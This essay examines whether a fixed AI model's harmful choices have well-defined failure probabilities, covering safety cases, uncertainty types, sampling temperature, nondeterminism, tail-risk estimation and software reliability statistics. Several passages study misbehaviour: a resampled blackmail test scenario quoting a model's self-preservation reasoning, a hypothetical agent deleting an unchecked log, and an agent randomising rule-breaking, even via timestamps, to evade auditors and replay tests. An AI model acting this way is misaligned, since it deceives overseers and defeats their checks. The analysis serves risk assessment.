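# Whether a deliberate choice by a fixed AI policy has a well-defined probability

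## What it means to give an AI model a failure rate

The failure rate of an AI model is the number of times it does something harmful per unit of exposure, such as an action, a task or a year of use. Engineers have long used such rates for valves, engines and control software, and people who assess AI systems have begun to borrow them. A typical claim is that a model takes a catastrophic action with a probability below one in a million per task. Such a number is fairly easy to interpret for a part that wears out. It is harder to interpret for a language model, an AI system that produces text and can also run programs and send messages if someone connects it to other software. After training, the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, can stay exactly the same for months, so the model does not wear out. Some of the harmful acts that worry safety researchers are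 also ones a model would take for a reason. It is not obvious what a probability refers to when the model is fixed and the act would be a choice.

Such claims belong in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including car-making and healthcare, began using them later (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung proposed them for the most capable AI models in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the term to training as well as deployment. A safety case need not contain a probability, and Feakins and colleagues warn against resting one on tests alone. They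 point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that a clean test record is only one part of the argument for its safety.

### Policies, slips and deliberate choices

An AI system's policy maps each input it may receive to a probability distribution over its outputs. For a language model, the input is all the text it receives, including instructions, files and the results of earlier commands. The policy is fixed when the weights and the sampling settings, which control how the software draws an output from the distribution, no longer change. A fixed policy can give different outputs for the same input, but the distribution they are drawn from stays the same.

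The mapping also covers inputs that nobody ever sends, so there are facts about what a model would do in a given situation, whether or not that situation arises. These facts are the model's dispositions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a disposition of this kind, a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend.

An action is a deliberate choice if the system takes it because of how it represents the action's consequences, and a slip otherwise. An AI agent that runs a power grid makes a slip if it burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance, an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). If the same agent overloaded the line because it represented the resulting outage as useful for some goal, the act would be deliberate,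 and the agent would have acted differently if it had represented the consequences differently. Shah and colleagues distinguish "mistakes" from harm that a system causes knowingly, but they use "knowing" very broadly, to include biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, so deliberate choice is a narrower category than theirs.

They distinguish mistakes from knowing harm because the two need different safeguards. With mistakes there is no adversary, so they expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to reduce the risk drastically. For knowing harm, they borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider. Failure rates come from the engineering tradition, but a goal-directed policy, meaning one whose actions vary with circumstances in ways that serve some goal, may belong to the security tradition.

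### From one input to one number

Let q(x) be the probability that the model takes the harmful action on input x. For an agent that works in many steps, x can be the whole task, including its starting conditions, and q(x) the probability that the harmful action occurs at any point in the run. If the model would delete a customer's database in three of every thousand runs of the same task, q(x) for that task is about 0.003.

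The input distribution D(x), which software engineers call the operational profile, describes how often a deployed model receives each kind of input. The failure rate per task, r, is the average of q(x) weighted by D(x).

The assessor does not know q(x) for every x. A copy of the weights does not settle the matter in practice, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. So the assessor considers several hypotheses about what the model is like. Write m for one such hypothesis, qₘ(x) for the harm probabilities that go with it, and C(m) for the assessor's degree of belief in it. The probability of harm on one task is then

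P(harm on one task) = Σₘ C(m) × rₘ, where rₘ = Σₓ D(x) × qₘ(x).

This formula includes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty treated as variation between repeated trials. Here it covers variation in the output when the same input is repeated (sampling randomness, inside qₘ) and variation in which task arrives next (inside D). Epistemic uncertainty comes from the assessor's lack of knowledge, and the outer sum over C(m) expresses it. An assessor who is also unsure about D can add rival input distributions to the list of hypotheses.

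For a run of n tasks the formula becomes

P(at least one failure in n tasks) = Σₘ C(m) × [1 − (1 − rₘ)ⁿ],

provided that tasks arrive independently and that one run leaves no trace in the next. C(m) stays outside the brackets. A million tasks mean a million draws from the input distribution and a million draws from the model's outputs, but the model is the same model throughout. Risk analysis has had room for this kind of layering since at least 1981, when Kaplan and Garrick, in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk through a set of triplets (a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences) and extended the definition to include uncertainty.

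### Frequency, chance and credence

The word "probability" can mean different things in different parts of the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) surveys several meanings, of which frequency, objective chance and credence matter most for a fixed policy.

A frequency is the number of cases with some attribute divided by the number of cases in a stated set, the reference class. If a coding agent has run ten million tasks and destroyed data in ten of them, the frequency is one in a million, and anyone with the records can check it. But the frequency depends on the class. If all ten failures occurred among a thousand tasks that gave the agent access to live servers, the frequency in that class is one in a hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a man's probability of living to 80, which differs depending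 on whether he is counted among males or among non-smokers. The size of the class also limits which frequencies are possible. A thousand tasks can only yield multiples of one in a thousand, and an event that happens only once has a frequency of 1 in its own class. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, therefore held that the probability of death of a single person "has no meaning at all".

An objective chance belongs to the world and does not depend on what anyone knows. The usual example is the chance that a radium atom decays within a given period. Some philosophers take chances to be tendencies of physical set-ups; Charles Peirce compared a die's tendency to land a certain way to a person's habit. David Lewis instead took them to be the probabilities in the best overall theory of the world, the one that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with what happens. On either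 view, a single event can have a chance. This makes objective chance a natural candidate for q(x), since the policy assigns a probability to an output even if the input arrives only once. However, Lewis held that a deterministic world has no chances between 0 and 1, while Barry Loewer argues that such chances can attach to a system's initial conditions. Computers commonly generate their "random" numbers with deterministic programs, so whether q(x) is an objective chance or only behaves like one depends partly on this dispute.

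A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Bruno de Finetti measured it by betting: someone with a credence of one in a million in an event regards one pound as the fair price for a bet that pays a million pounds if the event occurs. If a person's prices violate the axioms of probability, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Two people can satisfy the axioms and still disagree widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. A rule that Lewis called the Principal Principle ties credence to the world. Under this rule, someone who knows that the chance of an event is x, and has no further information about the outcome, should have a credence of x in it. This lets an assessor multiply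 credences by chances in the formula above, and the result is also a credence.

### One claimed rate, three different models

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for a user, receives one million tasks a year, and its developer claims a failure rate of one in a million per task. At least three situations are consistent with this claim.

(a) On each task, the model has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the harmful action, so q(x) is 0.000001 for every x.

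(b) The model always fails on one kind of task, which makes up a millionth of the traffic, and never fails on any other. Here q(x) is either 1 or 0, and the one-in-a-million failure rate is the frequency of that kind of task among the inputs.

(c) The assessor has a credence of one in a million that the model fails on every task, and puts the rest of their credence on it never failing. Under both hypotheses, no task has a small risk of failure, so the one in a million measures the assessor's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

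In all three cases, the expected number of failures in a year is one. In (a) and (b), with independent arrivals, the probability of a year without failure is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. In (c), the probability of at least one failure is one in a million, or 0.0001%, and if that happens, there are a million failures.

| | (a) Small chance on every task | (b) One rare kind of task | (c) Doubt about the whole model |
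|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one failure in a year | about 63% | about 63% | 0.0001% |
| At least one failure in ten years | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.0001% |
| Failures in a year that has any | usually one or two | usually one or two | one million |
| Same task again after a failure | almost certainly no failure | fails again | fails again |
| An ordinary task after a failure | almost certainly no failure | no failure | fails |

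The figure for (b) depends on how the rare tasks arrive. Suppose they come in batches, with ten in one year out of ten and none in the other nine. The average is still one failure a year, but the probability of at least one failure in a given year drops to 10%.

The cases also differ over longer use. Over ten years of operation, a failure becomes nearly certain in (a) and (b), while in (c) the probability of failure stays the same. In (c), a single harmless task is enough to rule out the bad hypothesis. A harmless task provides almost no evidence about (a), and none about (b) unless it is of the rare kind.

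An investigator who has saved the task and its starting conditions can run it again after a failure. The failure will almost certainly not recur in (a), but it will recur every time in (b) and (c), which the investigator can then tell apart by running an unrelated task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies a systematic version of this test to ordinary errors. It gives fixed models the same question at least 30 times and splits the error into bias, which stays the same across samples, and variance, which changes. It calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". If a failure is scored as 1 and a success as 0, then under squared error the variance on a task is q(1 − q) and the total error is q, so the share is 1 − q. This is 0.999999 in (a) and zero in (b), and it is also zero in (c) if the bad hypothesis is true.

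Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions, and running a failed task again often fixed it. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence for readings nearer to (a), at least for everyday errors, though the experiments did not measure events as rare as one in a million. In the multiple-choice tests, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from one sample to the next, so part of the variance there came from the input and not from the sampling.

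Re-running a task shows how consistently a model fails, but not whether the failure is deliberate. A model might misread a certain date format every time by mistake. Another model, for which the reasons for and against a harmful act are nearly balanced, might deliberately choose the act in some runs and not in others.

### The dispute over "aleatory" and "epistemic"

Some dispute that there is a firm line between the two kinds of uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. On that view, the uncertainty in (b) changes from aleatory to epistemic as soon as somebody sees how to search for the rare kind of task. The two kinds also occur together. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example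 of wind on a building. The wind varies by itself, but the engineer's statistics of the wind come from limited records and improve with more of them.

In machine learning, where the usual spelling is "aleatoric", the disagreement goes further. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more quantities than two words can distinguish. "Aleatoric" can mean the noise in the training data, the noise in the evaluation data or a quantity computed from the model's own predictions. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, from ICLR Blogposts, gives an example close to (c), in which a learner has ruled out every hypothesis except that an event never happens and that it always happens. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement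 among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses left.

Much of this disagreement is about the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the world, whereas a failure rate involves a human assessor's uncertainty about the model. The point about the modeller's choice applies here too. In this report, "aleatory" still means variation between repeated trials, which are repeated runs of one input for q(x) and successive tasks for D(x). "Epistemic" refers only to what the assessor does not know.

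Lohn doubts that probability is the right tool for the epistemic part. He argues that ignorance outweighs randomness in AI risk, and that a single number can hide how much ignorance there is. Someone who gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.25 might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't, or might be 0.1% certain that it will and 0.3% certain that it won't, with no idea about the rest. The credence in (c) is open to the same objection, since one in a million could reflect strong evidence that the model is safe or very little evidence of any kind.

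The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee's method for analyzing earthquake risk is a partial remedy. According to the National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the method keeps aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separate throughout and shows the epistemic part in full to the users of the analysis. For the coding agent, this would mean publishing the failure rate under each hypothesis next to the credence in that hypothesis. Readers could then tell a 63% probability of a failure this year from a one-in-a-million doubt about the whole model.

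## Randomness in how a fixed model's output is sampled

The probability q(x) that a model takes a harmful action on one input depends on how software draws text from the model. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax:

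p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high temperature spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) illustrate this in *The Token Not Taken* with a customer-support agent that has four possible next steps, each treated as a single token.

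| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting software usually picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Operators can also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods give every other token a probability of exactly zero.

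An action usually takes many tokens, and there are usually many ways to write it. A coding agent can delete a database with several different commands, and any of them can follow a different explanation. If H is the set of all outputs that count as the harmful action, then

q(x) = Σ_{y in H} Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The product is the probability of one complete output, and the sum adds these probabilities over all the outputs in H. If H contains a thousand outputs, each with probability one in a billion, q(x) is one in a million. For an agent that receives tool results as it works, the sum is over whole runs, and the assessor must either hold the tools' responses fixed or assign them probabilities too.

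This is the only sense in which a fixed policy's choice has an exact probability by construction. The weights, the input, the sampling settings and the definition of H together determine q(x). In practice, assessors have to estimate q(x) because there are too many possible continuations to sum over. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token continuations.

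### One decisive token

Suppose a coding agent's task comes down to one token with two options, "keep" and "delete", and the score for "keep" is 13.8 higher. With two options the softmax simplifies to

P(delete) = 1 / (1 + exp(13.8 / T)).

| Setting | Probability of "delete" | Expected deletions in a million such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | about one in a thousand | about 1,000 |
| T = 1 | about one in a million | about 1 |
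| T = 0.5 | about one in a trillion | about 0.000001 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |

The weights and the input are the same in every row, but the failure rate varies by a factor of a billion, even excluding greedy decoding, where it is zero. Since the operator can set this number, it may not describe the model's choice at all.

The scores rank tokens, whereas a choice is between actions. This is a problem for the view that the score gap is the model's real preference and the temperature only adds noise, even though the operator can't change the gap and "keep" stays ahead at every temperature. If a model gives a 40% probability to a token that begins a refusal, and 30% to each of two tokens that begin different ways of complying, greedy decoding refuses every time, while sampling at temperature 1 complies 60% of the time. It would be odd to say that the greedy output shows what this model really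 prefers.

The number is better understood as describing the weights and the settings together. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, treats a language model as a family of probability distributions, one for each prompt, and holds that different settings "effectively correspond to different LLMs". That fits the definition of a fixed policy, which includes the sampling settings. A developer who claims a rate of one in a million therefore needs to state the temperature and any cut-offs, and the claim no longer holds if a customer can change them. In the two-token example, a top-p setting of 0.95 would reduce the probability of "delete" to zero.

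The claim also depends on how often the agent faces the decision. If it faces the same decision 1,000 times in one task at temperature 1, with an independent draw each time, it deletes the database in about one task in a thousand.

### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but its output can still vary. In an experiment described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Qwen3-235B responded to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

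The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The last digits of a model's scores can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text then builds on a different token.

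When Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. This slowed the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The variation can be large enough to affect test results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% in a 16-bit number format, and hardly varied in a 32-bit format. Changing the batch does not always change the output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt to Qwen3-8B produced the same output in three of four batches as it did alone, and in the fourth the output differed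 from token 58 onwards.

According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these last-digit differences can swap two tokens when their scores are close. They would not directly overturn a gap of 13.8, but they could change a nearly tied token earlier in the run, and the agent might then reach the decisive point with different preceding text and a different gap. A claim that greedy decoding makes a harmful action impossible on some input therefore has to hold for every batch in which that input might appear.

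One way to handle this is to count the state of the server as part of the input. The output for each input is then fixed, and the variation moves from sampling into the input distribution D(x). At higher temperatures, the input can also include the seed, the number from which a deterministic program normally generates the "random" numbers used in sampling. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed produce the same text if their scores match exactly. To replay a failure, an investigator would need a record of the seed and the batch as well as the task.

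### When the reasoning settles the action

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. If r is the text of the reasoning, then

q(x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(harm | x, r).

Suppose that in one run out of a thousand, a model's reasoning includes the thought that nobody will check a certain log. In those runs the model almost always deletes the log, and in all other runs it leaves the log alone. The probability of deletion, q(x), is then about one in a thousand. Almost all of the randomness is in whether the thought comes up, and hardly any is left by the time the model acts.

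In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut a model's chains of thought at different sentences and let it continue from there. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. The researchers picked eight prompts on which its answers varied, and it said yes 46% of the time on average. Common sentences that pushed it strongly towards no included ones describing the applicant as overqualified. Each prompt stayed the same across samples, so the answer depended partly on which points the model happened to raise.

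They also used a test scenario in which a model can blackmail a man named Kyle over an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Models often bring back an idea that has been removed, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a relatively large effect on the outcome. Removing sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect. So in the log example, if a model writes that nobody will check the log and then deletes it, an assessor has to resample to find out whether the thought caused the deletion or was a rationalisation that made no difference.

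Reasoning can also make an outcome much less random than the tokens that lead to it. If each of 1,000 tokens had an independent 1% chance of irreversibly ruining a run, about one run in 23,000 would succeed. Models do much better because they can correct their mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine reasoning models on maths, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. It disrupted their reasoning at five different points by inserting text such as random characters, Wikipedia passages, invented facts and wrong steps, then sampled eight continuations. In most settings, the models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered better, and early disruptions did more damage.

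An agent that competently pursued a harmful goal would presumably recover from its slips in the same way. On inputs where it had that goal, it would reach it, and q(x) would be close to 1 even though no two runs had the same text. Self-correction could also make a model safer, if the model notices that it has strayed into a harmful plan and drops it. Von Recum and colleagues did not test harmful choices, so both points are extrapolations. Their results also seem to conflict with Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning made more of a model's error random. The choice of problems may explain part of the difference, since von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model could already solve, whereas Hägele and colleagues were analysing errors.

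### Whether sampling noise is a choice

Suppose the coding agent in the two-token example, sampled at temperature 1, deletes the database in one run out of a million. It represented the consequences of deletion the same way in the other 999,999 runs, and only the random number was different. It seems wrong to call this deletion a choice. It is more like a muscle twitch, so one in a million would be the rate of such twitches rather than the probability of a deliberate act.

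One can reply that the policy is nothing more than its output distribution. The weights produce two scores, and the software turns the scores into a distribution. The weights contain no separate verdict in favour of "keep" that sampling occasionally corrupts.

Beckers gives a technical argument that supports this reply. A model can be described as a deterministic function of the prompt and some hidden random numbers, but many different functions produce the same distribution of outputs. Beckers describes two functions that agree on how often each output follows each prompt, but disagree about a model that has just answered 1. Under one function, the model would certainly have answered 0 if the prompt had been different, while under the other it would certainly still have answered 1. We can't tell which function is right from the distribution alone. Beckers therefore prefers to treat the sampling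 as truly random, so that the answer to "what would the model have done on another prompt?" is the distribution for that prompt.

I think the reply is right about what a policy is, but it does not follow that every draw from a policy is deliberate.

A single draw can't show whether the agent acted because of the consequences, but an assessor can test this by changing the consequences and measuring the probability again. If "delete" stays at one in a million whatever the database contains, that probability is a rate of slips. If it rises to one in ten when the database holds evidence that would get the agent shut down, the distribution responds to consequences, and a deletion in that situation is at least partly a choice. The agent's next steps are also evidence, because after a slip, an agent that corrects itself would try to restore the data or report the loss if it still could.

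### Randomising on purpose

An agent can also have a reason to choose randomly. In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan to choose between actions with set probabilities, and it helps against an opponent who could exploit a predictable pattern.

Suppose an agent would gain by breaking a rule unnoticed and lose if caught, and an auditor can pay c for an inspection that prevents all the damage. A violation without an inspection costs the auditor d. If the agent breaks the rule with probability v, the auditor expects to lose v × d by not inspecting and c by inspecting. In equilibrium these are equal, so v = c/d. If an inspection costs £1 and a violation does £1 million of damage, the agent breaks the rule one time in a million. The auditor also randomises, inspecting just often enough that the agent gains nothing on average from a violation.

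In this example, the one-in-a-million probability of breaking the rule is part of the agent's strategy. It depends on the auditor's costs, and would rise to one in a thousand if an inspection cost £1,000. The agent deliberately chooses the distribution and has a reason for the probability it uses, but it has no reason to break the rule on one occasion rather than another.

A language model could carry out a mixed strategy by giving two tokens suitable scores, but the operator's temperature setting would distort the probabilities. A 10% probability at temperature 1 becomes about 1.2% at temperature 0.5. The model could avoid this by calling a random-number program, or by basing its action on an arbitrary detail of the input, such as the last digit of a timestamp. If it used the timestamp, it would act the same way every time an investigator re-ran the saved task, so a test for sampling randomness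 would find none.

### Estimating a small probability on one query

The obvious way to estimate q(x) is to run the same input many times and count the harmful outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using five small models and 313 harmful requests, none of which used a trick to get around the models' training. For each request, they took one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at temperature 1, and another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

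| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling is expensive when harmful answers are rare. If q(x) is one in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 samples will contain no harmful answer at all. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They first make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations as it runs, for example by weakening the pattern associated with refusals. They then sample from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

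estimated q(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ | x) / s(yᵢ | x).

Here k is the number of samples, h(yᵢ) is 1 if answer yᵢ is harmful and 0 if not, and p and s are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to that answer. Suppose 30% of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 3,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then 0.3/3,000, or one in 10,000.

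If the two models differ too much, a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues blend the models' token probabilities, or use the unsafe model to generate only the start of an answer and the original model to generate the rest. They choose the combination that should give the least variable estimates. Their results matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also needed fewer samples to estimate how often two of the tested models flattered users or made up facts in response to harmless but leading questions.

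These are estimates of q(x) exactly as defined above. The checks against plain sampling used 10,000 samples per request, so they can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights and relies on a judge that can make mistakes. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original is capable of, the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues did not test reasoning models or agents, and in most of the harmful answers the model was going along with a user's request rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

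They also had another model, Grok-3, reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was 0.00000093, just under one in a million. For one rewording of the question, it was 19%.

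## Uncertainty about inputs and the debate over software failure rates

Engineers argued over whether a fixed program can have a failure rate long before language models existed. Most programs involve no sampling. If a banking program has a fault that makes it crash whenever a customer's balance is exactly zero, the fault is there from the first day, and the program crashes every time for those customers only. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli accept that in one sense "software reliability is meaningless", because a program is either correct or incorrect.

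The usual answer is that the randomness lies in the inputs. Nobody knows when the next customer with a zero balance will appear, so nobody can predict the next crash. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) treats a program's correctness as a function of its input alone, and formally defines its probability of failure as the probability that it gives a wrong output on an input drawn at random from the input distribution. For such a program q(x) is always 0 or 1, as it was for the coding agent that always failed on one rare kind of task.

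Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, consider a die that a robot hand throws in a closed room. Someone who recorded the die's position, speed and spin at release, along with the air currents, could calculate which face will land on top. For someone who knows only that these quantities fall within wide ranges, each face has a probability of 1/6. If the ranges are narrow enough, one face is almost certain. Ladkin and colleagues therefore doubt that the 1/6 is a property of the die. They compare this idea to treating a road accident as a propensity of the cars involved. A program's failure rate describes the program together with a way of supplying its inputs, just as the 1/6 describes the die together with a way of throwing it.

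### The Bernoulli model

The simplest mathematical version of this answer is the Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each end in success or failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, state that it assumes the outcomes of successive trials are independent and the probability of failure, p, is the same on every trial. For a program with a stable input distribution, p is the failure rate r.

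In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Ladkin builds the process from an urn of balls. Each ball stands for one past run of the program and is labelled with the number of that run's input. It is white if the run succeeded and black if it failed. Common inputs have many balls and rare ones have few. If someone repeatedly draws a ball blindly, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs the urn, the probability of drawing black is the same each time, whatever came before. This holds even though all balls with the same input number have the same colour.

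The same picture can include a language model's sampling randomness if some inputs x have balls of both colours, with a share q(x) of black ones. The probability of drawing black is still r, so an assessor who only counts failures does not need to know how much of r comes from sampling and how much from the inputs. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, also calls the uncertainty in a program's execution "aleatory".

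### How many clean trials a claim needs

If the two assumptions hold, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants to show that the failure rate is below p with 95% confidence needs a clean run so long that a program with a failure rate of p would produce it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the assessor needs about 3/p clean trials for 95% confidence. Since ln(0.01) is about −4.6, 99% confidence requires about 4.6/p. To support a claim of one in a million, the assessor therefore needs about three million clean trials at 95% confidence, or 4.6 million at 99%.

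The 95% is a confidence level, not a credence. To get a credence that the failure rate is below p, the assessor also needs a starting opinion about the rate. Suppose they start by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, their credence that the rate is below p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, which reaches 95% after almost the same number of trials as the confidence level does. But after three million clean trials, the same assessor would put the probability of another three million at only about 50%. Other starting opinions give different answers.

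The formula is behind a table in Annex D of IEC 61508-7, part of an international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the table, which includes these figures for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown:

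| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 | 460 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The figures are 3/p and 4.6/p, with p at the stricter end of each range. Ladkin and Littlewood get figures ten times smaller by using the other end, since any failure probability below 0.0001 is good enough for level 4. Littlewood and Strigini also object to the use of ranges, because a user wants to know that the failure probability is below some limit, not that it is above another. A failure probability of one in a million is ten times stricter than the strictest figure in the table for systems of this kind.

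Both camps accept that the count works only under demanding conditions. Daniels and Tudor point out that if engineers fix a fault after a failure, the count has to restart, because the earlier tests were of a different program. Further training of a language model also restarts the count. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the assessor must detect every failure. If a monitor catches only a random half of failures, the assessor needs six million apparently clean tasks to support a one-in-a-million claim. If the monitor always misses one kind of harm, no number of tasks provides any evidence about it.

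### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Butler and Finelli apply the same reasoning to aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. Their main example is a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so a test that waits for a single failure would be expected to take this long:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
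|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of such a system on test.

Some hoped that engineers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

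Testers of language models have an advantage here, because they can run as many copies as they can pay for. A thousand copies of a coding agent, each working on ten-minute tasks, would finish three million tasks in about three weeks. The number of trials is therefore not a decisive objection to a one-in-a-million claim about short tasks, though it would be to a one-in-a-billion claim, which would take the same copies 57 years to test. Butler and Finelli call a failure rate of one in a million per hour "moderate reliability" and reserve "ultrareliability" for rates below one in ten million.

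### Whether software has a failure rate at all

In *The failure rate of software*, Singpurwalla (1995) goes further than Butler and Finelli, arguing that it generally makes no mathematical sense to talk about the failure rate of a piece of software. He holds that where it does make sense, the rate is personal and exists only in the software engineer's mind.

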